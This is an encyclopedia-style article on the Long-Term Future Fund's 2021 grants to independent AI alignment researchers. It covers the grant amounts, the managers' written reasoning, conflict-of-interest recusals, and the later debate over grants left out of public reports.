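# The Long-Term Future Fund's 2021 grants to independent alignment researchers

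## The fund and its three 2021 reports

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a small grantmaker that gave donors' money to individuals and new projects working on risks to humanity's long-term future. It ran from 2017 until August 2026 as part of EA Funds, a group of charitable funds that came out of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good. Its remit included pandemics and nuclear war, but it came to work mostly on AI. In 2021 the fund made three sets of grants, and its managers published signed explanations for many of them. Some of the money went to independent AI alignment researchers.

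Alignment researchers study how to build AI systems that reliably do what their designers and users intend, even once those systems are more capable than the people checking them. Developers train modern AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so a system can do well in training and still have learned the wrong goal. In 2021 few employers paid anyone to work on alignment. Adam Gleave, one of the fund's managers, wrote in EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), the first of the year's three payout reports, that he knew of only one academic lab with a critical mass of people in technical AI safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. Doctoral students who cared about the subject often ended up in labs that worked on something else. Adam Shimi, who had just finished a doctorate in distributed computing, had trouble finding a post at an organisation during the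 pandemic and asked the fund for a year's pay.

The state of the field also made it possible to work alone. In the next report, *July 2021* by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, fund manager Oliver Habryka described alignment as a very early-stage field, with many problems that still had no clear formulation. Someone with a stipend could work on such problems at home and post the results on the Alignment Forum, a public website for alignment research. People who do paid research without a job at a laboratory, university or institute are called independent researchers.

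### Who decided

A committee of fund managers, not the donors, chose the recipients. Matt Wage left the committee early in 2021, and Asya Bergal, a manager since June 2020, took over as chair in February, according to Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023). Gleave and Habryka stayed on as regular managers. Gleave was a doctoral student at CHAI, and Habryka ran LessWrong, a discussion site popular with alignment researchers.

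EA Funds did not advertise these posts. It asked existing managers, trustees and advisers to suggest people, and 66 new candidates applied, according to the announcement *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers*. Candidates wrote a trial grant evaluation and a document of ideas for grants, which reviewers usually graded without knowing the author. Successful candidates got two-year terms, with the spring 2021 round as probation. EA Funds defended the private search by saying that managers control large sums and see sensitive data, and that managers with wide networks do better work. Rebecca Kagan, a later manager, described a drawback in a comment on Bergal's essay. She wrote that managers short of time relied on their personal networks, so applicants whom they or their friends already knew had a much better chance.

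Guest managers joined the regular team for a limited time and worked under supervision. Daniel Eth, Ozzie Gooen and Evan Hubinger were guest managers for the May grants. Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had become a permanent manager by June, and Luisa Rodriguez then joined as a guest for the summer.

One manager investigated each application and wrote an evaluation, and colleagues scored the application. John Wentworth's application for $35,000 got the highest possible score from four of the six managers that spring; one gave it a lower score and one did not score it. Since the field was small, managers often knew the applicants. Under EA Funds' draft rules, a manager with close working, personal or household ties to an applicant was supposed to leave the discussion and the vote, but could still answer questions as an outside referee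 would. Hubinger, who was mentoring Shimi for about an hour a week, recused himself from the vote on Shimi's grant, and Gleave did the same for a grant to CHAI.

This work was a sideline for everyone who did it. Bergal said the usual commitment was three to ten hours a week, and in 2023 EA Funds as a whole had only one full-time employee.

### Three reports, $4.7 million

A payout report lists the recipients, amounts and purposes for one set of grants, and includes write-ups, in which fund managers explain individual grants and sign their names. The three reports for 2021 came out over about fifteen months.

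| Report | Grants covered | Published | Total | Grantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Since November 2020 | 27 May 2021 | $1,650,795 | 27 |
| July 2021 | Through July 2021 | 18 January 2022 | $982,469 | 18 |
| December 2021 | August to December 2021 | August 2022 | $2,081,577 | 34 |

The May report's publication date comes from Bergal's forum post (2021), and the July report's comes from a dated list of forum posts beneath EA Funds' notice on applications. In the December report, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues gave an acceptance rate of 54%. This is higher than the rate for all applications because it excludes desk rejections, which are applications that managers turned down without a full evaluation.

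The totals add up to $4,714,841, which somewhat overstates what the fund itself spent. EA Funds expected another grantmaker, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, to reimburse up to $220,000 of the May money under cost-sharing deals for an academic lab and a pandemic app. The July total includes $10,000 for Dan Hendrycks, who did not take it. The December count of 34 grants is correct only if it includes two grants, worth $110,000, that private donors paid after the fund referred the applications to them, and two more that the recipients asked to keep out of the report. With the full reimbursement, the fund itself would have spent closer to $4.4 or $4.5 million.

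Even so, this was a big jump from the roughly $1.4 million the fund had spent in all of 2020, and small donors could not cover the increase. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave $675,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in time for the July report. Two large institutional grants arrived at the end of the year, after which Bergal expected the fund to depend mainly on larger funders.

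### From rounds to rolling applications

Until the middle of 2021, the fund took applications in three rounds a year, roughly 50 per round. EA Funds had already published deadlines of 13 June and 3 October for the rest of the year, but on 17 June Jonas Vollmer (2021) announced in *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime!* that the rounds were over. Anyone could now apply at any time for $1,000 to $500,000, and sometimes more. The managers aimed to decide most cases within 21 days and all within 42.

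For people living from one stipend to the next, the date of a round could decide whether they applied. One past recipient replied to the announcement that they knew of people who would have applied, found no round open, and moved on to work they thought less valuable. Bergal, who credited the idea to Gooen, called the switch the biggest change of the chairmanship and thought it had brought in good applications that other funders never saw.

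Taking applications on a rolling basis also brought in many more of them. In 2020 the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million. In the year to March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million. Rolling applications probably don't explain all of that growth. Bergal said the fund also got more applicants because of the collapse in late 2022 of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had paid for many similar projects. But the last cycle of 2021, a year before FTX failed, already had as many grantees as all of 2020.

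The committee worked part-time and coped badly with this volume. Between January 2022 and April 2023 the median applicant waited 29 days for an answer, and the mean wait over the fund's whole history was 54 days. Managers also discussed the grants less. By 2023 each application usually went to one manager, with Bergal as the usual second reader, and Bergal wrote that the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". The public write-ups became shorter too. Those from May often give several paragraphs of argument and doubt, but many of the December grants have only a line stating their purpose. Bergal attributed the change to more grants and too little time. Long write-ups became rare after that, so 2021 is the last year for which the managers left a detailed account of most of what they did.

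### What individual alignment researchers received

Across the three reports, 17 named people received money for technical alignment research or for training towards it. Where someone appears twice, the table gives their total.

| Recipient | Report | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Shimi | May, December | $77,355 | A year of independent research, then a top-up grant |
| Alexander Turner | May | $30,000 | Formalising how AI systems can avoid side effects |
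| Amon Elders | May | $250,000 | Doctorate with a focus on AI safety |
| David Reber | May, December | $23,273 | Work on a cautious learning agent, then time to read during a doctorate |
| John Wentworth | May | $35,000 | Tools to test whether AI systems form the same concepts as people |
| Marc-Everin Carauleanu | May | $2,491 | Paper or post on what the evolution of altruism implies for alignment |
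| Nick Hay | July | $150,000 | Test environments for AI systems, as a visiting scholar at CHAI |
| Aryeh Englander | July | $100,000 | Lost income while taking a doctorate part-time |
| James Bernardi | July | $28,320 | Eight months of research with an Oxford doctoral student |
| Andrei Alexandru | July | $27,645 | Fees for a master's degree at Cambridge |
| Dmitrii Krasheninnikov | July | $85,530 | Extra support during a doctorate at Cambridge |
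| Kai Sandbrink | July | $4,950 | Doctorate at Oxford |
| Joe Collman | July | $35,000 | Independent research on supervising AI with the help of AI |
| Alex Flint | July | $80,000 | Independent research on optimisation, knowledge and agency |
| Chad DeChant | December | $90,000 | Finishing a doctorate at Columbia |
| Benedikt Hoeltgen | December | $19,020 | Ten months of research with a group at Oxford |
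| Aysajan Eziz | December | $45,000 | Nine-month apprenticeship with Wentworth |

The grants counted here total $1,083,584, or 23% of the $4.71 million. They include only grants to named individuals for their own technical work or study. This rule excludes grants to organisations, grants for research on AI strategy and forecasting, and grants to unnamed recipients. It also excludes $50,000 that a private donor paid Wentworth in the December cycle on the fund's recommendation. The rule matters most for David Krueger's $200,000 grant, which was for students and computers at a new alignment lab in Cambridge. Counting that grant as support for an individual would raise the share to 27%.

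The rest of the money went to academic groups, training programmes, AI governance, forecasting, biosecurity, and smaller items such as a voting-reform campaign and a book on the history of longtermist thought. It included $305,000 for a summer fellowship in interdisciplinary alignment research and $177,000 to set up the Centre for the Governance of AI as a separate nonprofit. Most of the forecasting money was $200,000 towards a tournament on existential risk.

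As far as the write-ups show, only six of the 17 recipients had no university or laboratory behind them: Shimi, Wentworth, Carauleanu, Collman, Flint and Eziz. Together they received $274,846, about 6% of all the money in the three reports and only a little more than the grant for Elders' doctorate. Seven others were taking degrees, and Reber had started a doctorate by the time of his second grant. These student grants came to $608,125, more than half of what the 17 received. The remaining $200,613 went to Hay, Bernardi, Hoeltgen and, in his first grant, Reber, who worked with academics or inside their groups.

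A commenter on EA Funds' notice about rolling applications accused the managers of treating graduate school as the default and independent research as suspect. One manager replied that the fund paid for many fewer people to attend graduate school than to do independent research, but admitted that only a detailed count could settle the question. Among the named alignment researchers, students received more money than independents. Whether they also outnumbered independents or roughly matched them depends on how one classifies people like Turner, who was paid for a research project during his doctorate. But the manager was describing the fund's grants in general, and the claim could still be true once independents working on strategy or forecasting and the unnamed recipients are counted.

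### The fund in 2026

The LTFF has closed and accepts neither applications nor donations, according to the notice on its own page, EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*. Etherington's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026) dates the announcement to 11 August 2026. By then the fund had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, by EA Funds' count. The three 2021 reports cover about a tenth of those grants and 13% of the money.

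Caleb Parikh, who led the fund at the end, gave the reasons for its closure in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Other grantmakers had moved into the area, and the fund's managers thought their other work was more useful. Parikh also cited legal friction with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that had merged with EA Funds the year before, according to CEA's *Building sustainable momentum*. Grants to individuals were among those that required the most legal work.

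About $3.7 million remained when the fund closed. The outgoing managers kept control of roughly $2.8 million, much of it to be granted through Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that Habryka had just started. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) expected them to allocate the final balance late in the year. The other $0.9 million or so became seed money for a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Lowe Lundin heads it full-time, and it still makes small grants to individuals, typically between $10,000 and $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. Parikh did not want to give the old name to Lundin's team. In Parikh's view, the LTFF's track record mostly reflected particular people's judgement, and a new team had yet to earn that reputation.

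## The managers' written reasons for funding alignment researchers

The 2021 write-ups are the best record of how the managers applied that judgement. They wrote most of them before anyone could know how the research would turn out, and they were open about their doubts. But they wrote up only the applications they had approved, and EA Funds showed grantees the drafts before publication, so the harshest opinions are probably missing.

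Hubinger often split his reasons into an inside view and an outside view. The inside view was his own judgement of a research idea. The outside view was evidence that didn't depend on understanding the idea, such as the applicant's past work and references.

### Track record before agenda

John Wentworth asked for $35,000 to build tools for testing what he called the natural abstraction hypothesis. The hypothesis is that people and AI systems that learn about the same world will mostly arrive at the same concepts, because some concepts, such as "tree", summarise it so well. If this also holds for the things people value, an AI system might turn out aligned more or less by default. Wentworth had argued in an earlier post that the chance of this was not negligible.

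Hubinger found the project very exciting, mainly because he thought a better understanding of abstractions would help researchers see how AI models work internally. But he would have supported Wentworth even if the project hadn't excited him. He wanted researchers who had already done good work to have "a sort of tenure", so that they felt free to pursue ideas that other people didn't find exciting.

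A university gives tenure after years of publications and reports from outside referees. Wentworth's record was mostly forum posts, and in their favour Hubinger cited his own opinion and those of Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, all three of MIRI. Hubinger considered MIRI researchers good judges of agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they reason, which was Wentworth's main subject. That is reasonable, but three colleagues in a small specialism are likely to share many opinions about which ideas are promising, so their judgements are less independent than they seem.

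Hubinger also applied the tenure argument to people who had no such record themselves. David Reber wanted $3,273 to build a working demonstration of a cautious learning agent that Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at Oxford, had described in theory. Hubinger suspected that the agent's safety guarantees would not hold in deep learning, because developers can't fully control what kind of agent their training produces. He backed the grant anyway because Cohen had a strong record and was keen to work with Reber, and because he thought Reber would learn from the project.

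Reber soon stopped working with Cohen, and the fund paid James Bernardi $28,320 to work on the same project. In the July report by Bergal and colleagues, Hubinger mentioned Bernardi's solid engineering background but mostly referred readers back to the reasons for Reber's grant, and he preferred not to second-guess Cohen's choice of partner. In the December report by Bergal and colleagues, Habryka similarly had little information about Aysajan Eziz but supported a $45,000 apprenticeship because he wanted more people to work with Wentworth. The grants to Reber, Bernardi and Eziz, which relied heavily on other people's reputations, came to $76,593, more than twice what Wentworth got in May.

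Alexander Turner's $30,000 grant was his third from the fund. Turner worked on impact measures, which penalise an AI system for changing its surroundings more than its task requires. Habryka had admired his way of working since 2019. Turner reviewed mathematics textbooks publicly, asked for criticism early, and started on parts of the alignment problem before he had mastered the usual background. But Habryka thought impact measures were very unlikely to lead to much progress on the core problems, and warned readers not to take the first grant as an endorsement of that research direction. He wrote that he probably would not have recommended that grant, or at least not for as much money, if other researchers he trusted hadn't been excited about the work.

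By September 2020 Habryka had become more open to the approach but was still sceptical. He also argued that because nobody else is likely to pursue a promising idea that many people doubt, funding it can be a better use of money than funding a popular one. For the 2021 grant he quoted these earlier assessments and did little new investigation.

So Hubinger and Habryka could both fund research they didn't believe in, Hubinger if he trusted the researcher and Habryka, at least in Turner's case, if someone he respected believed in the research. Two years later, the managers still hadn't settled how much such evidence should count. They disagreed about projects that none of them found convincing but that had a good researcher or a good reference behind them, according to Linch Zhang, Caleb Parikh and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*.

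### Doubts about working alone

Gleave set a fairly high standard for long-term independent research because he thought it was hard to be productive in isolation. Adam Shimi's $60,000 application met it mainly because Shimi had learned to do research during his doctorate, had weekly mentoring from Hubinger, and eventually wanted to work at an organisation. His topic mattered little to the decision. The grant would pay for a year of supervised work while he looked for a job.

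Gleave liked Shimi's research. He praised Shimi's literature review on goal-directedness, the question of what it means for a system to pursue a goal, and thought that universities and AI companies gave people too little credit for this kind of summary. Shimi also planned to define the term formally. Gleave doubted that Shimi or anyone else would find a definition that everyone accepted, but expected the attempt to reveal hidden assumptions. His main worry was that Shimi's papers on distributed computing had only six citations, though one had appeared at a leading conference. Gleave didn't know the field well enough to judge the papers, so he relied mostly on Shimi's recent writing about AI.

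Daniel Eth described the dangers of working alone in more detail when he explained an $80,401 grant to Tegan McCaslin for research on AI forecasting and strategy. It was her third grant from the fund, and Eth wrote partly for other long-term independent researchers. He was most concerned that they can drift away from what their field needs and produce work of almost no value. He added that they get too little feedback, which harms their projects and their development as researchers, and that even good work may go unnoticed because no organisation circulates it.

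Eth thought McCaslin had avoided the drift but that her research got less attention than it deserved. He advised her to publish more unfinished work, which could bring her readers and criticism. McCaslin compared bird brains with primate brains, and evolution with deep learning, for clues about how AI might develop. Eth saw good reason to do this kind of research outside a university, because he expected many academics to dismiss such questions as too speculative, and few had the right mix of expertise to answer them.

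Joe Collman's $35,000 grant was also his third. He studied ways to use AI to help supervise AI, including debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Gleave credited him with finding a new problem in debate, though not one of the most pressing. Collman had also proposed splitting each debater into separate agents and hiding some information from one of them. Gleave thought this was promising but couldn't assess it fully, because Collman had not yet written it up in detail.

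After several years of funding, Gleave would normally have expected a clear record of finished projects. He gave Collman the benefit of the doubt because risky research may take a long time to produce results, but warned that concrete output would count for more if Collman applied again. Collman had been given the freedom to try things in advance, whereas Wentworth had earned it through his earlier work, which was Hubinger's reason for treating his grant as something like tenure.

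Habryka raised none of these worries about Alex Flint, who got $80,000 after working independently for about a year. Habryka rated his output among the best from independent researchers. Flint examined the assumptions behind how researchers frame problems in AI and alignment, and Habryka thought this helped keep the field working on its core problems. He wrote that people are tempted by easier problems because they can make progress on them and gain prestige even if the results are less useful. He thought Flint sometimes lost something important when simplifying a problem, but found even that informative. In his write-up, Habryka didn't mention a mentor, an exit plan or what would happen at renewal.

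The difference between Flint's case and Collman's may be due to their output, since Habryka could point to specific posts he admired. But it also reflects who wrote each evaluation. Gleave, who worked in a large group at CHAI, treated isolation as a drawback that something had to offset. Habryka ran LessWrong, where many independent researchers published.

Later managers still looked for signs that an applicant could cope alone. When asked in 2023 about junior people seeking grants for independent research on AI governance, Zhang named experience of fairly independent work and access to good mentors, which made people less likely to lose direction or become depressed. *The Grant Decision Boundary*, a fictionalised list of applications that the fund narrowly accepted or rejected, includes a six-month stipend to continue independent safety research.

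### Bets on newcomers

When applicants had little or no record in alignment, the managers had to rely on the idea, the applicant's working environment or the person's general promise. Nick Hay's $150,000 grant was the easiest of these decisions. He had a doctorate in machine learning from Berkeley under Stuart Russell, who was going to advise him at CHAI along with Andrew Critch. Hay wanted to build simulated environments in which an AI system has to fit in with a group of existing agents by working out their roles and taking one on. Hubinger looks for tests that are hard for an interesting reason. Fitting in has no precise definition, so he expected a system to need complex feedback to learn it, as it would in real alignment problems. He said this was probably the grant in the July report that he was most excited about.

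Marc-Everin Carauleanu, who was almost unknown to the managers, asked for $2,491 to study how evolution led humans to care about one another for their own sake. Hubinger was enthusiastic about the idea because evolution is the only known case of a simple optimising process producing something as intelligent as a human. He took the choice of topic as a sign of good research taste. He had also talked to Carauleanu and already knew his collaborator, Bogdan-Ionut Cirstea. Hubinger applied only a slightly lower standard because the sum was small, since he believed the field could usually find money for good projects.

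Andrei Alexandru, a software engineer, got $27,645 for a master's degree in machine learning at Cambridge. Hubinger favoured funding most committed applicants who wanted to gain skills or a credential in machine learning, and little that he learned about Alexandru changed this view. Alexandru did not yet know much about AI safety, but he was clearly interested, and Hubinger saw no strong sign that he might harm the field.

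Aryeh Englander's $100,000 grant was a harder decision, which Hubinger called "quite marginal". Englander worked on AI at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, a large institution with close ties to the US government. He wanted to work there half-time while taking a doctorate at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. The laboratory would lose some useful work, and his degree would have little name recognition elsewhere. But the laboratory might become important in AI, and he needed a doctorate to lead a safety project there. Hubinger's case for the grant relied on Englander's assurances that his employer respected the university and that he planned to stay.

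Grant sizes mainly depended on what applicants asked for and what their plans would cost them, rather than on the fund's confidence in them. The fund gave Englander nearly three times as much as Wentworth, despite Wentworth's top scores. Englander's grant replaced lost salary, and Carauleanu's paid for a short piece of writing.

### Paying for doctorates

Gleave generally liked paying for doctorates, which train researchers and give them a useful credential, but he worried about adverse selection. Governments, universities and supervisors all fund doctoral students, and the strongest candidates can usually get money from one of them. A disproportionate number of the people who apply to a small charity will therefore be those whom other funders have rejected.

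Amon Elders explained that he needed the money because, as a non-UK citizen, he was ineligible for most British funding after Brexit. The deadlines for the rest fell earlier in the year, so he would have had to wait until the following year to start. He received five offers, including from Oxford, Cambridge, UCL and Imperial. The offers are better evidence than these write-ups usually provide, because they came from academics outside the fund's network.

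Gleave's remaining worry was that Elders, who got $250,000, might choose a topic of no long-term importance and then find it hard to change direction. Gleave also wrote elsewhere in the May report that when the fund paid for a doctorate, it had most often just helped someone to start sooner. If Elders could have won a scholarship a year later, the fund's largest grant to an alignment researcher in 2021 mainly let him start earlier.

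Gleave looked for similar explanations in other cases. Shimi had been job-hunting in a pandemic. Chad DeChant, who got $90,000 in December to finish his doctorate at Columbia, had changed supervisors to work on AI agents that report their own actions, and his new supervisor had no grant to pay him. Linch Zhang later applied the argument to whole projects in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023). Zhang wrote that if a project is well known among effective altruists but has no funding, other grantmakers have quite possibly rejected it, and they may have sensitive reasons that they keep private.

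For top-up grants, which add money to an existing stipend so that a researcher has more time to work, Gleave tried to calculate what an extra hour of research was worth. He estimated that $20,000 a year would let a doctoral student do between two and eight more productive hours a week. Assuming 50 working weeks a year, each extra hour would cost between $50 and $200.

| Extra hours a week | Extra hours a year | Cost per hour | Gleave's view of that price |
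|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | $200 | Leaned against, but uncertain |
| 4 | 200 | $100 | Weakly in favour |
| 8 | 400 | $50 | Very excited |

These views applied to the median junior AI safety researcher. For a particular person, Gleave might accept a price four times higher or lower. At $400 an hour, $20,000 has to buy only one extra hour a week, but at $25 an hour it has to buy 16. So the result depends heavily on how good the manager thinks the student is, and also on the estimate of two to eight hours, for which Gleave gave no data.

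Gleave also argued for top-ups because he preferred ten researchers who each produce 1.1 units of work to 11 who each produce one, although the total output is the same. A smaller group spends less time on communication, and a higher average standard improves the field's reputation, which affects who joins. However, he admitted that people already doing a doctorate would probably stay in the field anyway, so money that helps someone start one could make more difference.

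In July, Gleave justified Dmitrii Krasheninnikov's $85,530 grant by referring readers to the May argument. Gleave added only that Krasheninnikov's earlier research showed a clear interest in safety, and that his supervisor at Cambridge was David Krueger, who shared his interests and whose lab the fund had also supported. Gleave did not publish a new estimate of hours. At $100 an hour, the grant would have to buy about 855 hours of extra research. If the money lasted four years, that would be a little over four hours a week, about the point at which Gleave was weakly in favour.

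In December, Hubinger agreed to a $20,000 grant to free up Reber's time for reading about AI safety, but not to pay for Reber to stop teaching during his doctorate. Hubinger thought the teaching was useful experience and was still unsure about Reber's research.

### References and recusals

The May report names five grants for which managers stayed out of the vote and the final discussion. Only Shimi's went to an individual for technical alignment research. The others went to CHAI, Daniel Filan's podcast on AI risk, David Manheim's project on the structure of AI risk, and the research organisation Rethink Priorities.

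Recused managers still influenced grant decisions. Gleave told his colleagues that CHAI's research engineers had been helpful, and Hubinger cited this in favour of the grant. In Shimi's case, Hubinger's mentoring was both the conflict of interest and one of Gleave's main reasons for approving the grant, and applicants whom no manager knew would have needed other evidence in their favour.

Habryka had argued a year earlier that strict recusal would do more harm than good. The draft policy in *Request for Feedback* (Habryka, 2020) required recusal for close relatives and for current or recent romantic partners, but only disclosure for housemates, close friends and collaborators. Habryka wrote that often only one or two managers knew enough to assess a project, and they were also the most likely to know the applicant. Once they stepped back, nobody argued for the grant, and it usually failed.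 Another commenter, Ben Pace, pointed to Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder, which accepted some risk of bias to find exceptional projects.

Several people disagreed. Will Bradshaw thought close friendship or active collaboration should obviously require recusal. Jonas Vollmer replied that a recused manager could still supply information while the others voted. The grants to Shimi and CHAI show that Vollmer's arrangement could work, but not how often it failed, because a payout report would omit any application rejected for lack of an informed supporter.

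The July and December reports contain no recusal notes, and EA Funds' draft rules didn't require managers to publish them. In December, Hubinger wrote the evaluation of Shimi's $17,355 top-up, which he called a "very robustly good grant". He did not say whether he was still mentoring Shimi.

In the comments on Bergal's 2023 essay, Rebecca Kagan criticized the fund's reliance on personal networks as a problem beyond individual conflicts. She said "insular funding" made it easy to back effective altruists and members of the related rationalist community, but left the fund much less likely to notice promising people from outside. Kagan had left the fund because of other duties, and chose not to return partly because she doubted a system that moved money mostly within existing social circles with little supervision. She wanted the fund to hire managers with more time, even if they had less expertise,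 and to give them more support.

Nobody answered Kagan directly, but Bergal and Parikh discussed her proposed remedy with another commenter. Bergal said that, in her experience, weaker evaluators sometimes rejected excellent applications or missed serious problems, and she then had to read the applications herself. Parikh said that some grants that look borderline to one person look harmful to a more experienced manager. These are good reasons to be careful about hiring, but they don't address Kagan's point that known applicants had an advantage.

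The 2021 grants offer some support for her view. Even the riskier grants usually involved someone familiar to the managers, such as Cirstea for Carauleanu's grant or Wentworth for Eziz's. But part of the problem arose before the managers saw an application. After a quick look at about 200 top applications, Parikh estimated in 2023 that 50% to 60% of the applicants had heard of the fund through the effective altruism community, and under 5% through online searches. In the same discussion, Eth wanted more ways into alignment for academics who disliked effective altruism or the rationalist community. The payout reports omit rejected applicants, so there is no way to tell from them whether outsiders with equally good ideas also did worse once they had applied.

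## Unnamed grantees and the end of compulsory public reports

The managers also held back some information about people they did fund. In the May report, EA Funds listed $33,000 for an alignment researcher who wanted to stay anonymous. The grant was for safety research with an emphasis on how AI systems learn from human preferences. Hubinger wrote that he was only moderately excited about the project and called the grant somewhat speculative.

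Hubinger wrote that the managers had not made this decision lightly and would agree to anonymity only if the applicant's reasons were compelling, as he believed these were. He didn't publish the reasons, but he said that the managers had asked Daniel Ziegler of OpenAI, who had no role at the fund, to look at the grant, and that Ziegler thought it looked "pretty solid". He also said that the evaluation involved no conflicts of interest.

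These assurances replaced checks that readers could no longer make. The May report named both Shimi and his mentor, Hubinger, so anyone could ask whether Hubinger had too much influence on that grant, but nobody outside the fund could ask this about an unnamed researcher. Ziegler's opinion helped, although the managers had chosen whom to ask and published only two words of the answer.

The managers could also refer applicants who wanted no publicity at all to a private donor, who would pay instead of the fund and didn't have to report the grant. Between November 2020 and the May report they referred two applications, worth $120,000, but did not say whether privacy was the reason.

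### Privacy without a special case

Less than six months later, on 13 November, Asya Bergal and Jonas Vollmer announced in *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees* (2021) that applicants to any of the EA Funds could decline a public report. For individuals and new organisations, declining would "very rarely" affect their chances of funding, and the fund would contact anyone for whom it made a substantial difference. Established organisations might have a slightly lower chance if they declined, but they could usually have individuals' names left out. If the managers were uncomfortable making a private grant with EA Funds' money, they might ask to forward the application to private donors or another large funder.

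In May the applicant had needed a compelling reason. Now Bergal and Vollmer assumed that many people had valid reasons. Their announcement did not mention outside referees or conflict-of-interest statements.

Bergal explained the change in the comments. Several people had told the funds they weren't applying because they didn't want a public report. Some might worry about their job prospects, for example, or not want it widely known that they needed money for mental health support. Bergal wanted the LTFF to become a default funder for individuals and new organisations, and thought funding more people was worth the loss of transparency.

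The fund's write-ups show why someone might hesitate to apply. A future employer could read Gleave's worry about Shimi's citations or Hubinger's doubts about Englander's grant, and applicants could not know beforehand what a manager would write about them. Bergal didn't say how many people the reports had put off, and it would have been hard to find out because most of them would never have contacted the fund.

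### What donors objected to

A commenter called DevonFritz raised the first objection, doubting that paying for personal mental health support was the best way to improve the long-term future. DevonFritz would be less willing to donate if the fund made many such grants, while other donors might be more willing, but neither group could act on its view without knowing about the grants. As a compromise, DevonFritz proposed that the fund publish categories and totals, such as $100,000 for individuals' mental health in the last quarter, without naming anyone.

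Bergal liked the idea and promised to discuss it with others, but also wanted grantees to be able to opt out of even very broad categories. Bergal thought most would agree to be included if asked. The proposal would have answered DevonFritz's question about what kinds of work donors were paying for, but it would not have shown whether the managers were favouring people they knew.

In April 2022 another commenter, jayquigley, worried that donations might vanish into "mysterious black holes". Caleb Parikh, who had just become interim head of EA Funds, replied that private grants were referred to private funders, so donors' money didn't pay for projects they could barely see. This doesn't match the fund's later figures, at least as a description of its general practice. In the payout report *April 2023* (2023), Bergal, Zhang and colleagues counted 52 grantees since January 2022 who had asked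 not to be reported publicly, but only two grants that the managers had referred to other funders.

Parikh also said that EA Funds was mostly for donors who were happy to rely on the managers' judgement. In August 2022, RobertJones pointed out that Giving What We Can, which recommends charities and funds to donors, was advertising EA Funds much more widely. Its website recommended funds to "most people", and the first four on its list all belonged to EA Funds. RobertJones argued that most people cannot judge whether individual fund managers are trustworthy. Linch Zhang, by then a fund manager himself, agreed that there seemed to be a mismatch, though he thought EA Funds' animal welfare and global health funds were easier for outsiders to assess than the LTFF. In April 2024, Julia Murdza noted that Giving What We Can was still marketing the funds in the same way.

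The harshest critic, a forum user called "some person", wrote that optional reporting had turned the fund into a "black box", and that the managers could be giving money to charities run by their friends without donors ever knowing. The user was willing to trust the managers' reasoning but wanted to verify their decisions, so that donors could object.

Someone from EA Funds answered that the vast majority of projects did not opt out and that the charity's trustees oversaw large grants. The figures mostly support the first point, since the 52 unreported grantees were about 16% of the 327 in that period. The trustees' oversight is less reassuring, because those 52 received about $27,000 each on average, so many of their grants may have been too small for the trustees to examine. EA Funds did not say what it counted as large.

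The same critic asked why donors couldn't give only to publicly reported grants. EA Funds replied that this would make no practical difference. A small proportion of donors supplied most of the money, so if one person's gift could pay only for public grants, the managers could use more of the other donors' money for private ones. The critic objected that a fund with more money will, on average, make more grants of every kind. That is probably true, but it also explains why the restriction would have achieved little.

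Zhang was more blunt, advising people who weren't comfortable trusting the managers to donate elsewhere. He suggested established organisations, good projects in their own networks, or the new Longtermism Fund. A commenter on *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees* called this approach troubling and compared it to a conman's request for trust. Zhang was hurt. He wrote that he had tried to work out how to defend himself and realised he couldn't without sophisticated audits and information he didn't have. The commenter did not really suspect him of fraud, and guessed that the private grants were small and mostly sensible, but had no way to check.

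The same commenter said that Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed EA Funds, listed in its accounts the organisations to which it gave at least £25,000. If so, only individuals and recipients of smaller grants could remain entirely anonymous. Another participant doubted that the list was complete, because a large university grant from the May report seemed to be missing, but expected nearly all the private grants to go to individuals anyway.

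In November 2022, just after FTX collapsed, the critic who had complained of a black box asked whether the managers now understood why people hesitated to give to funds that didn't disclose where their money went. FTX's failure made it harder to ask for trust based on good intentions and added to Kagan's doubts about the LTFF, though it was not evidence that the fund had misused anything.

### How much the public could not see

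The last cycle of 2021 began three months before the new terms took effect, so they can't explain every case of anonymity in it. In the December report, Bergal and colleagues listed six grants to unnamed recipients worth $192,262, about 9% of the total, including one under a pseudonym. They left out two more grants at the recipients' request, without giving their amounts or purposes. They didn't explain why the six recipients were anonymous or say whether anyone had a conflict of interest.

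The gap was larger for alignment research. Three of the six grants to unnamed grantees, worth $134,125 in total, paid for technical alignment work. Named individuals received $191,375 for alignment research and study in the same cycle, so about 41% of the money for individuals' alignment work went to unnamed grantees. One of them got $90,000 for six months of independent research, a grant Bergal explained in one sentence. No named independent alignment researcher received that much in a single grant in 2021.

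Two other applications that cycle, worth $110,000, went to private donors for reasons other than privacy, and the report named both applicants. One was Wentworth, whose plans were so open-ended that the managers feared some of the work might fall outside what a charity could fund. The other was Peter Hartree, who had worked at the careers charity 80,000 Hours and wanted to study independently. Habryka noted that it is sometimes hard to prove that independent study benefits the public.

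The fund published fuller figures for later periods. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) gives totals for both unnamed and unreported grants.

| Period | Unnamed grants | Unreported grants | Unreported share of money recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| August to December 2021 | 6 ($192,262) | 2 (amount not published) | Not published |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | No total published | 52 ($1.41 million) | 11% |
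| May 2023 to March 2024 | 25 ($790,251) | 13 ($529,819) | 8% |

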